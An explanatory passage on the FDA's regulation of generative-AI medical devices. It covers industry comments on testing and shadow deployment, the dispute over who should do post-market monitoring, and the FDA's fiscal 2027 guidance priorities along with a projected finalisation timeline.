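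The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to let small differences in how the agency describes a device lead to very different requirements. It favors testing a tool on defined clinical tasks over testing it for what the paper calls general "competency", a term borrowed from the training of doctors. It also asks for examples of when silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, produces reliable enough evidence. Those examples would also help hospitals, which face the same question each time they restart a tool.

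Commenters will probably keep disagreeing about who should do the monitoring. Healthcare Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, medical groups said this was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed new requirements. The manufacturer is better placed to run the monitoring because it can compare many hospitals. But it can't see which patients turned out to have sepsis unless the hospitals tell it, so they have to take part too.

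On 1 October 2026, the FDA published its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. The agency plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and to draft guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). These are goals, and one of the seven final documents on the priority lists was carried over from last year. The PCCP guidance took 20 months to go from draft to final version. If the generative AI draft appears at the end of the fiscal year, in September 2027, and takes as long to finalise, the final version will appear in about May 2029.
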